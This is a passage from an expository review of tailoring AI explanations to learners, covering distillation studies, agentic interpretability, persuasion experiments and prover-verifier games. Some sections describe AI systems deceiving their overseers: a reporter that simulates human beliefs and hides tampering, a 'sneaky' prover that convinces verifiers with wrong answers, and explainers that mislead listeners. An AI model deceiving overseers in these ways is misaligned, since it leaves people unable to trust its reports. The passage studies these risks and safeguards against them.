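The teacher's explanations also helped the student on later questions that the teacher did not explain. After five rounds of two explained examples each, the student's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% after the same examples without explanations. But a model of the student also makes it easier to lower the student's accuracy. When the teacher explained the questions with the lowest expected utility first, accuracy fell to chance by the time the teacher had explained 60% of the questions.

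### Finding the games that taught the bot

Pfau suggested showing a professional the games that taught a go bot to outplay that player. Suppose the professional plays move a in some position and the finished bot plays move b. Saved copies of the bot from different stages of training would show when it came to prefer b. A convenient measure of the preference is the margin

m = log p(b) − log p(a)

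where p is the probability that the network gives each move. A training step on a game z changes the network's parameters by −η∇L(z), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. It therefore changes the margin by about −η∇m·∇L(z). The explainer could rank the games from the period when the margin became positive by this number, and show the professional those at the top.

This ranking depends on the professional only through the choice of position and move a. It identifies the games that changed a half-trained network, but the professional may already know everything in them and might learn a lot from a game that had no effect on the bot.

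A more fully learner-specific method would rank games by their influence on the learner. For a student network with parameters θ, the same approximation gives the fall in its loss on a test position after one training step on game z:

η ∇L(test; θ) · ∇L(z; θ)

The same example can help one student and harm another. If students estimate a number by moving their guess slightly towards each example they see, and the true value is 1, an example of 0.5 helps a student whose guess is 0 and harms one whose guess is 0.8. Similarly, games that a bot played against itself early in training, when it was still weak, might improve a beginner's play but be useless or harmful to a champion.

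The calculation needs the student's gradients, which nobody can obtain from a person. Using it for a professional would require building a network that learns as the professional does. The problem is much easier for machine students, and researchers have tested many ways of choosing training examples to suit a particular student.

### Do small students need weaker teachers?

Much of this research concerns reasoning models, language models that write out a solution step by step before answering. Developers often train a smaller student model on a larger teacher model's solutions, which is called distillation. The solutions are then the explanation, and the student's accuracy on new problems can be the quality score R.

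Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, asked whether the best solutions depend on the student. They trained ten students, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One experiment compared long solutions, in which the teacher reflects on its own steps, with short ones. Another compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for some of the students:

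| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and all five larger students did better with long ones. Li and colleagues suggest that small students lack the background knowledge to follow complex reasoning. In support of this, a small student that already specialised in mathematics lost less from long solutions than a general one of the same size.

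The tailoring gain can be calculated from these scores. The ten students average 42.4 if each gets the solution length that suits it better and 40.5 if all get long solutions, so the gain is 1.9 points. For the choice between the large and the small teacher, the gain is only 0.6 points. Some students are affected much more than these averages suggest, since the wrong length lowers the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score by about 7 points and the 32-billion-parameter student's by nearly 14.

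Training a student on a mixture of long and short solutions can work better than training it on either kind alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 and a Llama student of similar size scored 35.1. The Llama student scored 33.1 with only short solutions and 32.5 with only long ones.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, replied that the comparison lacked a baseline. They repeated it, adding the students' scores before distillation, and found that in most cases distillation had made the student worse. Much of the original comparison was therefore between students harmed to different degrees. They also objected that Li and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the effect of the reasoning but removes one of the stronger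 teacher's main advantages, its ability to solve more problems.

For their own experiments, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 varied reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. They used every correct solution from each teacher, and only students smaller than their teachers. When they compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and on eight of these the smallest students tended to learn more from the weaker teacher. When they compared long and short solutions, only two of ten tasks showed the corresponding pattern. On tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets. When they repeated four tasks with three random seeds, no advantage for the weaker teacher was consistent.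 They do not deny that small students can struggle with strong teachers, but they advise developers to check first that distillation helps at all, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the gap between the teachers is large.

### One good teacher for many students

A larger comparison gives a better idea of how much the choice of teacher should depend on the student. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five students on solutions from each of 11 teachers and averaged the results over three runs. The students were base models, which had not yet had training to follow instructions. The table gives scores on four mathematics benchmarks for six of the teachers, with the average over the five students added in the last column:

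| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-14B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 | 50.4 |
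| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 | 50.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 74.6 | 49.7 |
| Each student's best | | 34.2 | 61.9 | 52.0 | 28.2 | 77.4 | 50.7 |

Yang, Lai and colleagues conclude that a teacher's effectiveness is highly specific to the student. The best teacher does differ between students, but giving each student its own best teacher raises the average score by only 0.3 points over the 50.4 achieved with Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, the best single teacher. The true gain may be even smaller, because picking each student's highest score after seeing the results partly selects for lucky runs. However, four of the five students are Qwen models, and a more varied population might benefit more from tailoring.

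The results show much more clearly that a model's own ability is a poor guide to how well it teaches. GPT-OSS-120B scored high itself but had the second-lowest average among the 11 teachers. Picking the teacher with the highest score of its own would lose 1.6 points compared with the best single teacher, about five times the gain from tailoring.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, reached a similar result with a different method. Using 84,396 solutions from 12 reasoning models, they gave weak models progressively longer openings of a solution and measured how often the weak models completed it with the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, again GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for how much its solutions helped the weak models. Yet two quite different weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, ranked the 12 in almost the same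 order, with a correlation of 0.90. This agreement favours a learner-agnostic choice of teacher. However, the weak models only read the solutions and did not train on them, and a ranking of whole teachers can hide differences in which individual solutions suit which student.

### Choosing and rewriting individual solutions

Tailoring may have more to offer when the explainer chooses a solution for each problem separately. Yang, Lai and colleagues propose a way of scoring each one with the student's own predictions. As the student reads a solution, it gives a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of the actual token is −log of its probability, and its rank is 1 plus the number of tokens that the student considered more likely. The rank-surprisal ratio of a solution is

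RSR = (sum of the ranks of its tokens) / (sum of their surprisals)

A lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1 has a surprisal of 0.11 and a ratio of 9.5, so the student has little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.001 and rank 50 has a ratio of 7.2 and is probably too strange to learn from. A token with a probability of 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of only 0.87, because the student gave it a low probability but still ranked it near the top. The measure therefore favours solutions that are new to the student but not too strange to learn from.

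Surprisal alone is less informative than the rank-surprisal ratio. When the student was Qwen-2.5-7B, solutions from the teacher Magistral-Small had an average surprisal of 0.55 and led to a score of 47.6. Those from Qwen-3-8B had an average surprisal of 0.65 and led to 52.0, while those from GPT-OSS-20B, at 1.36, led to 42.7. Across the 11 teachers, the rank-surprisal ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with how well the students did after training. Choosing solutions by this ratio also worked better than existing selection methods for all five students.

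The right amount of novelty may depend on the student's size, so a rule that selects for novelty can help one student and do nothing for another. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compares training on likely and unlikely solutions, and reports that medium-sized students moved closer to the teacher mainly with unlikely ones. Students with 7 billion parameters moved closer with either kind, and the smallest students struggled to approach the teacher at all.

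Another way to measure fit is to test the student on the solution itself. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reveals part of a correct solution and counts how often a given student completes it successfully. The test resembles Roytburg and colleagues' but produces a separate score for each pairing of student and solution.

Selection is limited by the quality of the candidates. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) points out that a teacher writes its solutions to solve the problem, and they may include failed attempts that a student does not need. Filtering removes bad solutions but does not adapt the remaining ones to the student. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a method that starts from the student's own reasoning and repairs it using supplied evidence, so that the lesson stays close to how the student already works. It also cites a warning that when a model composes reasoning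 to fit an answer it already has, the result can make a worse lesson even if the answer is correct.

### When the learner is a person

The learner models in these distillation experiments were unusually good because the students were language models. Researchers can read a student's probabilities directly, train many copies of it and compare the results. Even so, Saha's teacher reached only 71% when it used its predictions of the student, compared with 81% when it had the student's actual probabilities. The imperfect learner model caused that ten-point gap even though the teacher and the student belonged to the same family. A person is much less like the teacher, so the gap could well be larger for human learners.

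Fernandes and colleagues checked whether highlights fitted to a simulated student also appeal to people. Three volunteers ranked image highlights from four methods by how closely they matched the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision. The learned highlights came first by a wide margin. In the film-review task, the learned highlights also agreed fairly well with passages that people had marked as reasons for a verdict. They ranked a randomly chosen marked word above a randomly chosen unmarked one 73% of the time, compared with 68% for equal weights. These results suggest that highlights fitted to the simulated student pick out things people also find relevant. They do not show that seeing the highlights helps people predict the classifier better, which was the purpose of the training.

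An explainer can also exploit habits that only the simulated student has. Fernandes and colleagues report that some earlier explainers, trained directly for a student's accuracy, learned to highlight only punctuation or common words as a code for the answer. In their own method, the student must answer the outer examples without highlights, so the highlights cannot simply encode those answers. A pattern that speeds up one network's training could still mean nothing to a person. For images, the human rankings are some evidence against this, because a private code would be unlikely to match people's own explanations.

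The stand-in may also have the wrong background knowledge. Yang, Folke and Shafto note that experts can handle more complex explanations in their own field, possibly because they group information into larger units. A go professional sees a familiar corner sequence as a single unit, while a student network early in training has to learn it stone by stone. An explainer fitted to that network would spend much of the lesson on what the professional already knows, and might leave out a complicated variation the professional could easily follow.

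One could reduce this problem by training the stand-in on the professional's own games until it chooses the same moves. This would estimate what the player does before a lesson, the counterpart of c_pre. Estimating c_post also requires knowing how the player's moves change after different explanations, which an archive of games does not record.

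## Explanation by dialogue, and how far it can be trusted

Unlike an archive of games, a conversation lets an explainer see how a go player's answers change after each explanation and adjust the next one. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the explainer's job to a language model, which would teach its user about itself.

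### A model that teaches its user

They define a method as pursuing agentic interpretability if it proactively helps a person understand a model over many turns of conversation, by building up a picture of what that person knows. "Proactively" means that the model, besides answering questions, might clear up a confusion the user has not noticed or suggest what to look at next. The picture can be implicit in the conversation so far, for example in an earlier remark that the user knows nothing about gravitational waves, or it can be an explicit record of what the user has and has not understood.

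Kim and colleagues contrast explanation by dialogue with "inspective" methods, which include attribution, influence functions and probes. With these methods, a researcher analyzes a passive model and produces the same explanation for every reader. In a dialogue, the model takes part and each user gets a different explanation, which puts the proposal at the learner-specific end of Pfau's scale. A model with no information about the user would have to guess what to explain, or explain everything at length.

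The paper reports no experiments. One of its hypothetical examples extends the work on AlphaZero's chess concepts. In it, a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The model then introduces a concept that has no human name, sets puzzles about it and answers the player's questions. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance.

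The main limitation Kim and colleagues concede is that a conversation covers only what the user and the model bring up, so it may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. For high-stakes work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they think inspective methods may be the better choice. Even a cooperative model often cannot report why it behaves as it does, much as native speakers produce correct sentences without being able to state the grammar. For example, the probe of Qwen3.8 27B detected emphasis that the model did not report. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent rationale need not reflect the computation that produced an answer, and that a model asked to explain itself can introduce new errors.

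### Why the user's part makes testing hard

Researchers can compute integrated gradients before showing them to anyone. In a dialogue, the user's replies help determine the explanation, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". The explanation e in R(M, L, e) then depends on the learner L, so researchers can't write it down before the learner has taken part. If a user's reply could send the conversation in only three directions at each turn, ten turns would allow 59,049 different conversations. Researchers also can't test two explainers on the same person under the same conditions, because the person will have learned something from the first.

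Researchers can still assign many people at random to different explainers and compare the average results, but this is expensive. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as simulated users during development and real people for the final test. They also suggest having the model end each conversation with a written summary, like the minutes of a meeting, that people can share and dispute. This would be close to a learner-agnostic explanation, though each summary would still reflect one user's questions.

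### New words for machine concepts

Nisan hoped to shorten the lessons for go professionals by using concepts they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, focus on concepts people lack. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. For instance, AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol may reflect a general pattern that people had not thought of. Other machine concepts resemble human ones without matching them. Researchers who find a "sentiment neuron" may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar label would remind them to check.

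Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that ordinary language can already describe anything a person could understand. They accept that every concept may have a description, but argue that a long one is awkward to repeat and hard to combine with other words. They also consider the objection that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve, and reply that systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen the gap.

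Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers write prompts that use the new word, for example to request a certain kind of answer, and pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. They then adjust the new word's embedding until the model is more likely to give the preferred one. They change nothing else, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

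To capture a machine concept, they had Gemma, a small Google model, write several responses to each prompt and score them itself. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the training pair, so the new word came to mean what Gemma rates as good. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, but refused when asked for one that was extremely not good, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Across prompts, Gemma gave the "good" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2. The difference is small partly because Gemma gives most things a 4.

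Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then tested whether a model can say what a new word means. They trained words for seven simple concepts on 2,100 examples each and asked Gemma to describe them. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far Gemma's behaviour changed. In the table, 0% is Gemma's ordinary behaviour and 100% matches the training examples:

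| Concept | New word | Gemma's description | Gemma's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work nearly as well as the words themselves, although Gemma saw no descriptions of the concepts in training. But one synonym shows why this is weak evidence about people. Gemma suggested "lack" as one synonym for the word that produces single-sentence answers. Requests for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. They also cut the median length of responses from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. People would not read "lack"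 as a request for brevity, so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call it a "machine-only synonym".

This test is a quality score R with a language model as the learner, and "lack" is close to a private code. Pruthi and colleagues recommended using varied learners to protect against such codes, but using only language models might not have revealed this one, since it works on both Gemma and Gemini. The researchers also chose the seven concepts themselves, so the experiment shows that Gemma can often describe a concept people already have, but not whether a person could learn an unfamiliar one this way.

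### A reporter that simulates its listener

Tailored explanations can mislead the listener, which is a more serious risk than private codes. If an explainer is scored on how satisfied or convinced the listener is, a search for the best explanation for one person will find whatever most satisfies or convinces that person, whether or not it is true. A good model of the learner helps an explainer mislead as much as it helps it teach.

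Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, show how the problem could arise even when people reward only correct answers. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. To predict that picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The owners therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

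Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and gives that answer.

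People judge the training scenes correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers there. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the training score does not rule out the human simulator, not that training would produce it.

The problem gets worse when the people who supply the answers make mistakes. Suppose a strong amateur labels 1,000 groups of go stones as alive or dead to train a reporter for KataGo, and gets 20 wrong. If KataGo is right about all 1,000, a direct translator matches only 980 of the labels while a simulator of the amateur matches them all, so training favours the simulator.

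Agentic interpretability requires the explainer to build a model of the user, which is most of what a human simulator needs. A teacher uses that model to decide how to explain an answer, while a human simulator uses it to decide what the answer is. The user's approval doesn't show which of the two the explainer is. In an imagined exchange from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a user asks a human simulator for a superintelligent insight and is delighted when it tells them that all problems are the fault of their outgroup.

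### How persuasive current systems are

AI systems can persuade people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had at least reached the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the policies and had paid time to prepare. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the AI systems by about 13. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

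The evidence that tailoring caused this is weak. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on personalised persuasion as conflicting. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg's team found only small effects in 2025 and attributed more of the persuasion to factual richness. The 2026 experiments concerned policy opinions, so they do not show how easily people would accept a false account of how a model works. But the AI systems could raise agreement with whichever policy they had to defend, so agreeing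 with an AI after a conversation is poor evidence of having learned from it.

The same study also tested whether people could learn from a model through dialogue. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

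The debaters picked up the AI's visible habits with little or no measurable benefit. They may have had little else to learn, because the AI was no better than they were when limited to human speed. Individual coaching cannot give someone an advantage that depends on producing text faster than anyone can type.

### Checks on a tailored explanation

An explainer has less reason to flatter the learner if its score depends on what the learner can later do without help. When the aim is for the learner to predict a model's behavior, a learner who has gained only confidence will fail a test on new inputs. These inputs should include cases where the learner's earlier beliefs give the wrong prediction. Otherwise, an explanation that confirms those beliefs could look successful.

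This works only where someone can find out the right answer, and in the vault nobody can for the scenes that matter most. If people then judge the outcome by what they see on camera, the human simulator passes again.

Comparing the answers given to different people can expose some false ones even when nobody knows the truth. Suppose two professionals disagree about whether a group of stones is alive. A direct translator gives both the same verdict, though it may support it with different sequences of moves. A reporter that simulates each listener confirms what each already believes, so one of its answers must be wrong. Researchers could run this check with little effort by asking the same question with different descriptions of the user and comparing the claims rather than the wording.

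Consistent answers are much weaker evidence than inconsistent ones, because a reporter might simulate a typical person and give everyone the same answer. That answer would be wrong wherever people share a mistake. In the vault example, adding more viewers would not help, because the false picture would fool all of them.

Evidence from inside the model does not depend on what listeners believe. Kim and colleagues imagine an "open-model surgery", in which a researcher talks to a model while suppressing or amplifying parts of its activations, as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during surgery. If a Go model attributes a move to a weak group of stones, the researcher could suppress the features that represent the weakness and see whether the move changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence it does not control.

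The researcher must first identify the right features without relying on the model's account, so the difficulties with dictionaries and probes apply here too. But inspective methods would only need to test particular claims rather than explain the whole model, and the dialogue could then put those claims into terms the user understands.

### Training for a weaker checker

A different safeguard is to train the model to write answers whose errors a less capable reader can catch. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without this safeguard, rewarding it only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers had 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier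 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

The remedy involves a large model that writes solutions, called the prover, and a much smaller one that judges them, called the verifier. For a problem x and a solution z, the verifier gives a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Ideally, the pair would satisfy two conditions:

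- Completeness: for every x, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- Soundness: for every x, the verifier gives a score of 0 to any incorrect solution from any prover of the same family.

Neural networks can only approximate these conditions. Training alternates between the two models. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then trained in two roles. It is rewarded in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it. The next verifier also trains on these deceptive solutions, so earlier deceptions stop working and the prover has to find new ones.

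Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they could check them about as well as solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics and was much less accurate. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The helpful prover's explanations were fitted to one learner, a small verifier, but they also became easier to check for people who had no part in the training.

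The carry-over seems to depend on the verifier's size relative to the prover. The main results used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and solutions were accurate but hard to read when it was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned every setting, so better training might widen the range of verifier sizes that work.

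They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. They ran each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, though some verifiers eventually resisted the prover within the limits of the experiment. This illustrates the objection to tailoring, because explanations chosen only for their effect on one learner became convincing but mostly wrong. In another flawed pilot, human checkers did not become significantly more accurate over these rounds.

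Kirchner and colleagues' method made solutions easier to check but achieved about half of the improvement in accuracy that came from training for correct answers alone, a loss they call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as about 60% with the method and 80% with training for correct answers alone. They tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a separate translator then rewrites each solution for the verifier while keeping the solver's answer.

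In Kim and Lee's experiment with smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the original way. They acknowledge that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver. This requires much less than matching the solver's computation, because the translator can support the answer with an argument the solver never used. A reader may then have good reason to accept the answer and still know nothing about how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction between legibility, which lets a reader verify an answer, and explainability, which describes the model's reasoning.

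Both experiments used elementary mathematics with known answers, so they say little about questions that nobody can yet answer.

### Proof without understanding

Formal proof comes much closer to soundness than any trained verifier. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes every step of a proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by one of its models, many with Lean proofs. Mathematicians have to check the arguments in the rest themselves.

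Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model had earlier generated solutions to ten problems, each unsolved for at least ten years. OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten. Lean lets authors skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but these proofs contained no such gaps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, but that the mathematical arguments came from the AI system.

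Anyone with the software can repeat the check without trusting OpenAI or following the mathematics. A Lean proof is therefore learner-agnostic evidence that a theorem is true, at least for almost everyone with a computer. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem would also pass the check.

A successful check does not explain why the theorem holds, which idea made the proof work, or whether that idea would help with another problem. Mathematicians have to read the manuscript or the code to learn this, and how much they learn depends on what they already know. A specialist in graph theory may need only the new construction, while a student may first need several chapters of background.

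Tailored dialogue is safer here than in most settings because Lean has already verified the theorem, so a persuasive explainer cannot convince the reader of a false one. The reader could still come away with a mistaken idea of why the theorem is true. Asking the reader to prove a variation of it in Lean, without the explainer's help, could test for this. Little of what KataGo has learned can be checked this way, because nobody can prove which move is best in most positions on a full-sized board.

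## Testing explanations on student models and on people

Even when nobody can prove an explanation correct, researchers can measure what a learner can do after studying it. Most ask the learner to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The result depends on the learner, the inputs the researchers choose, and what the learner sees during the test.

### Taking the explanations away

Pruthi and colleagues illustrate their test with university admissions. An applicant who wants to predict a committee's decisions can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee gives a reason for each past decision, the applicant may learn its criteria faster. The applicant then has to predict the outcomes of new applications without being given any reasons.

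In the general version, a teacher model f_T labels a set of inputs. One student learns from the inputs and labels, and an identical student also gets an explanation with each label. Both then predict the teacher's labels on new inputs, without explanations. Their simulation accuracy is

A(f_S, f_T) = average over new inputs x of 1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}

where 1{…} is 1 if the student and the teacher agree and 0 if they don't. The value of the explanations is the second student's simulation accuracy minus the first's. The true label plays no part, so the student should copy the teacher's mistakes too.

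Students don't see explanations during the test because explanations can leak the answer. Suppose an explainer highlights the first word of every film review that the teacher calls positive, and the second word of every review it calls negative. A student who sees the highlights during the test can score 100% without knowing anything about how the teacher judges reviews. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that LIME, an established method, can also leak the model's answer because it shows a predicted probability, which usually gives the answer away.

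Pruthi and colleagues trained a BERT network to classify film reviews and used it as the teacher. It classified 93.5% of reviews correctly. Seven attribution methods each highlighted the 10% of words they rated most important. The methods often highlighted different words. For example, LIME and integrated gradients had only 16% of their words in common, compared with the 10% expected from random choices.

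The students were two sizes of BERT and two older recurrent networks called BiLSTMs. Training penalized some students for attending to words outside the highlights and taught others to predict the highlights as a second task. The table shows how many percentage points different highlights added to simulation accuracy, averaged over the two training-set sizes in each setting. "Leaky" highlights mark the start of the review in a way that encodes the answer. Layer conductance is a method related to integrated gradients.

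| Student and use of highlights | Random | Leaky | Integrated gradients | Layer conductance | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, penalty | −0.55 | −6.50 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 2.50 |
| BERT-base, second task | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 2.05 |
| BERT-large, penalty | −0.05 | −1.30 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| BERT-large, second task | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| BiLSTM, second task | 3.00 | 3.45 | 4.95 | 5.35 | 5.10 |
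| BiLSTM with attention, penalty | 0.05 | −9.95 | 3.00 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| BiLSTM with attention, second task | 0.10 | −0.30 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| Average | 0.41 | −2.21 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 2.48 |

Highlights based on the teacher's attention did best overall. Before averaging over training-set sizes, they improved the BERT students by 1.4 to 2.6 points and the BiLSTMs by up to 7. The leaky highlights usually hurt performance, as they should in a sound test. The plain BiLSTM was an exception, gaining about 3 points even from random or leaky highlights. More than half of its apparent benefit from attention may therefore come from having any second task, which is why it is useful to include random explanations as a placebo.

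Explanations help most when the student has few examples. In a question-answering task, a teacher's explanations raised the student's score by up to 7.9 points after 250 examples and 2.9 after 4,000, but no longer helped by 16,000. A go player who can study only a few hundred positions should therefore gain more from a good explanation than a network that trains on millions.

### Whether a ranking carries over to other students

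Pruthi and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each student and compared the rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. When only the settings of one BiLSTM changed, such as its size and learning rate, the average correlation was 0.95. Across different students and ways of using the highlights, it was 0.52, and the lowest of the 21 values was 0.28. Ignoring ties, two rankings with a correlation of 0.95 agree on about 97% of pairs, compared with 76% at 0.52 and 50% for random rankings. Testing only on variants of one network would therefore exaggerate how widely a ranking holds.

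Despite this disagreement, tailoring the highlights to each student would add little. The average benefit would be 2.62 points if each student got its own best highlights, compared with 2.48 if all got attention highlights. The tailoring gain is only 0.14 points because attention came first in five of the seven settings and close to first in the other two. One explanation can be a good choice for every student even when the rankings of the weaker methods differ a great deal. But all the candidates were highlights of the same length, and tailoring might help more with explanations in different forms.

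These results support attention highlights for a population of neural text classifiers that train on thousands of reviews. Pruthi and colleagues also tested highlights on 30 crowdworkers, split into three groups. Each worker studied 40 reviews with the teacher's verdicts and highlights, then predicted the teacher's verdicts on 20 reviews without highlights. Average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.14 for attention against random).

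The study was too small to detect an effect like the one in the student models. With 20 test reviews, a worker's score varies by about 10 points by chance alone. A study would need about 260 workers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 2.5 points. Attention highlights may therefore still help people, but a method that works best for student networks may not suit every learner.

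### Simulation by people

Hase and Bansal had run a more detailed test on people. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of classifiers of film reviews and personal income. In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output after a change to the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

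Both tests included equal numbers of cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. Otherwise a participant could predict an accurate model's answers by doing the task well. Participants also had to answer every question, so an explanation couldn't score well by applying to only a few cases.

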